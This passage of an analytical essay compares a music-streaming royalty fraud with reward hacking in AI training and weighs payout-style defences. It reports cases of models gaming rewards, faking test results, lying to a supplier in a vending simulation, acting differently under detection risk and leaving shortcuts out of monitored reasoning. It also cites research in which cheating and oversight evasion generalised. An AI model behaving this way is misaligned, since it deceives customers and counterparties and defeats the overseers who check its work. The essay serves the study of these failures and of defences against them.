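Intent is the most obvious difference. Smith admitted in court that he had lied. To judge whether a model recognised a harm and acted anyway, Anthropic examines what the model appeared to believe, what else it could have done, what it wrote in its reasoning, and how its behaviour changes when researchers alter the situation. A court looks at some of the same things. Smith's emails are convincing partly because he didn't write them for the streaming services to read. If the services had read his emails and withheld royalties whenever he mentioned bots, he would probably have stopped mentioning them, and the emails would be much weaker evidence. A model's written reasoning becomes weaker evidence in the same way if developers penalise what it reveals.

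Legal deterrence works on people who expect to be punished. A prison sentence for Smith might discourage another musician who reads about it. Nobody can imprison a model, and a training penalty changes only the model being trained. A model might still adjust its behaviour to a risk of detection, as Claude Opus 4.8 seemed to in the vending simulation. The law can also deter the people who build or use an agent, at least if someone can trace its actions to them.

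Smith had to pay for his experiments and wait months to learn whether a service would object. In training, a model can make thousands of attempts and get a score for each within minutes, so training can find loopholes that wouldn't be worth a fraudster's time. The developer pays for the computers, and that expense doesn't affect what the model learns unless the developer includes it in the reward.

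The losses also fall on different people. Fake plays mostly hurt other musicians rather than the service. A developer whose boat won't finish the race has wasted its own money and so has a strong reason to fix the reward. This difference narrows once people use the model. A coding agent that fakes a test result harms the customer who relies on the code, and a vending agent that lies to a supplier harms someone who never agreed to deal with an AI.

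Finally, a developer can retrain a model that hacks its reward, while a streaming service can only change its rules or exclude the fraudster. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves, under its assumptions, that a reward corrected with feedback is not hackable in Laidlaw and colleagues' sense. A streaming service would find it hard to get equivalent feedback on plays because it can't observe whether anyone was listening.

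Retraining can also make cheating worse. In *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, researchers trained a model to cheat on tasks where cheating did only minor harm, and its rate of successful cheating on seriously harmful tasks rose from 28 to 78 percent. In another experiment, training only on tasks without oversight raised the rate of successful cheating that required evading oversight from 23 to 50 percent. The tasks were artificial and similar in structure, so the size of the effect elsewhere is uncertain, but the results give developers a reason to take harmless-looking shortcuts seriously. Redwood Research adds that companies sometimes train new models on the output of older ones, which could pass on a fault.

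### Does "reward hacking" excuse the fraudster?

In AI research, "reward hacking" usually implies that the designer made a mistake. Nobody blames the boat for doing what the points rewarded. Applied to Smith, the term can make his use of thousands of false names sound like a clever response to a badly written formula. It also leaves out the musicians who lost money. A critic of the term might add that the services clearly banned bots.

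The same events can be both reward hacking, which describes how a measure failed, and fraud, which describes what a person did wrong. Skalse and colleagues already apply the idea of reward hacking to people, with the example of universities that reject their best applicants to look more selective. Keeping the two terms separate is still useful because one can apply without the other. *Sleepify* exploited the play count without deceiving anyone, and Smith's lies to the debit-card company didn't themselves inflate a measure.

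Calling the royalty formula open to reward hacking doesn't play down Smith's responsibility, because he committed fraud by exploiting it.

The term "reward hacking" could hide responsibility more easily when an AI agent is involved. If an agent ran bots and its owner collected the royalties, the owner might use the term to blame the software. He could be right, but a prosecutor would still want to know what instructions he gave and when he noticed the money. Calling the agent's behaviour "fraud", however, assumes an intent that the evidence may not show.

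### Which payout defences could work on AI?

The defences against fake plays may have counterparts in how models are rewarded during training and in how people pay for an agent's work.

| Payout defence | In training | In paying for an agent's work | Evidence on AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit the gain from any one source | Limit how much any one measure can add to the reward | Cap the fee that one customer or account can generate | Related experiments in training; otherwise an analogy |
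| Delay payment until someone has checked | Score the work after a later check | Hold the fee until complaints and refunds have come in | Analogy only |
| Make fakes cost more than they earn | Penalise detected cheating | Require a deposit that the owner can lose | Tested in training, where it can encourage concealment; otherwise an analogy |
| Hold intermediaries liable | No direct counterpart | Make the developer or operator pay for damage | Analogy only |

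Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, recommends limiting how far people can benefit from maximising a measure, for example by using it as a minimum standard. He was writing about human organisations, but experiments on AI give the idea some support. Skalse and colleagues describe cases where the true reward rises with the proxy at first, then suddenly collapses while the proxy keeps rising. Stopping before the collapse would have preserved the gain, though a developer who can see only the proxy may not know when to stop.

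User-centric payment is harder to copy in AI training, because it depends on the fraudster paying for his accounts, and a model in training spends no money to get its reward. Limits can also become targets. Manheim cites a concern that airlines responded to a legal maximum on working hours by scheduling crews as close to it as possible. A bot operator would presumably do the same with a cap of 1,000 plays.

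Checking before payment resembles Manheim's suggestion to decide part of a measure after the work is done, which makes the measure harder to game. People may find this unfair, and they have to wait for feedback. The delay would be a serious problem in training, which depends on scoring a great many attempts, but waiting should be easier with paid work. For example, the owner of a vending machine could wait for refund requests before counting an agent's profit, so that ignoring customers no longer looked like a success.

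Keeping the measure secret is an easier alternative, as Spotify does with its minimum number of listeners. Manheim warns that secrecy becomes less effective as people receive rewards and work out what earned them. A model in training receives far more rewards than any musician, so it may soon learn a secret rule that affects its reward.

The evidence is most direct for penalties, and Google's accident shows how they can fail. A larger penalty wouldn't have helped against shortcuts that the model never mentioned, because checking its reasoning would almost never have caught them. It was as if Spotify had charged only the artists who admitted to using bots. A penalty based on the finished work is harder to avoid by leaving a shortcut out of the reasoning, but a model may still learn to produce work that passes the check.

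Making intermediaries liable wouldn't change a model's reward unless those companies changed it. A rule like Spotify's charge on distributors could give businesses a reason to supervise the agents they supply or run. It could also lead them to drop any customer whose agent looked suspicious, including customers who had done nothing wrong.
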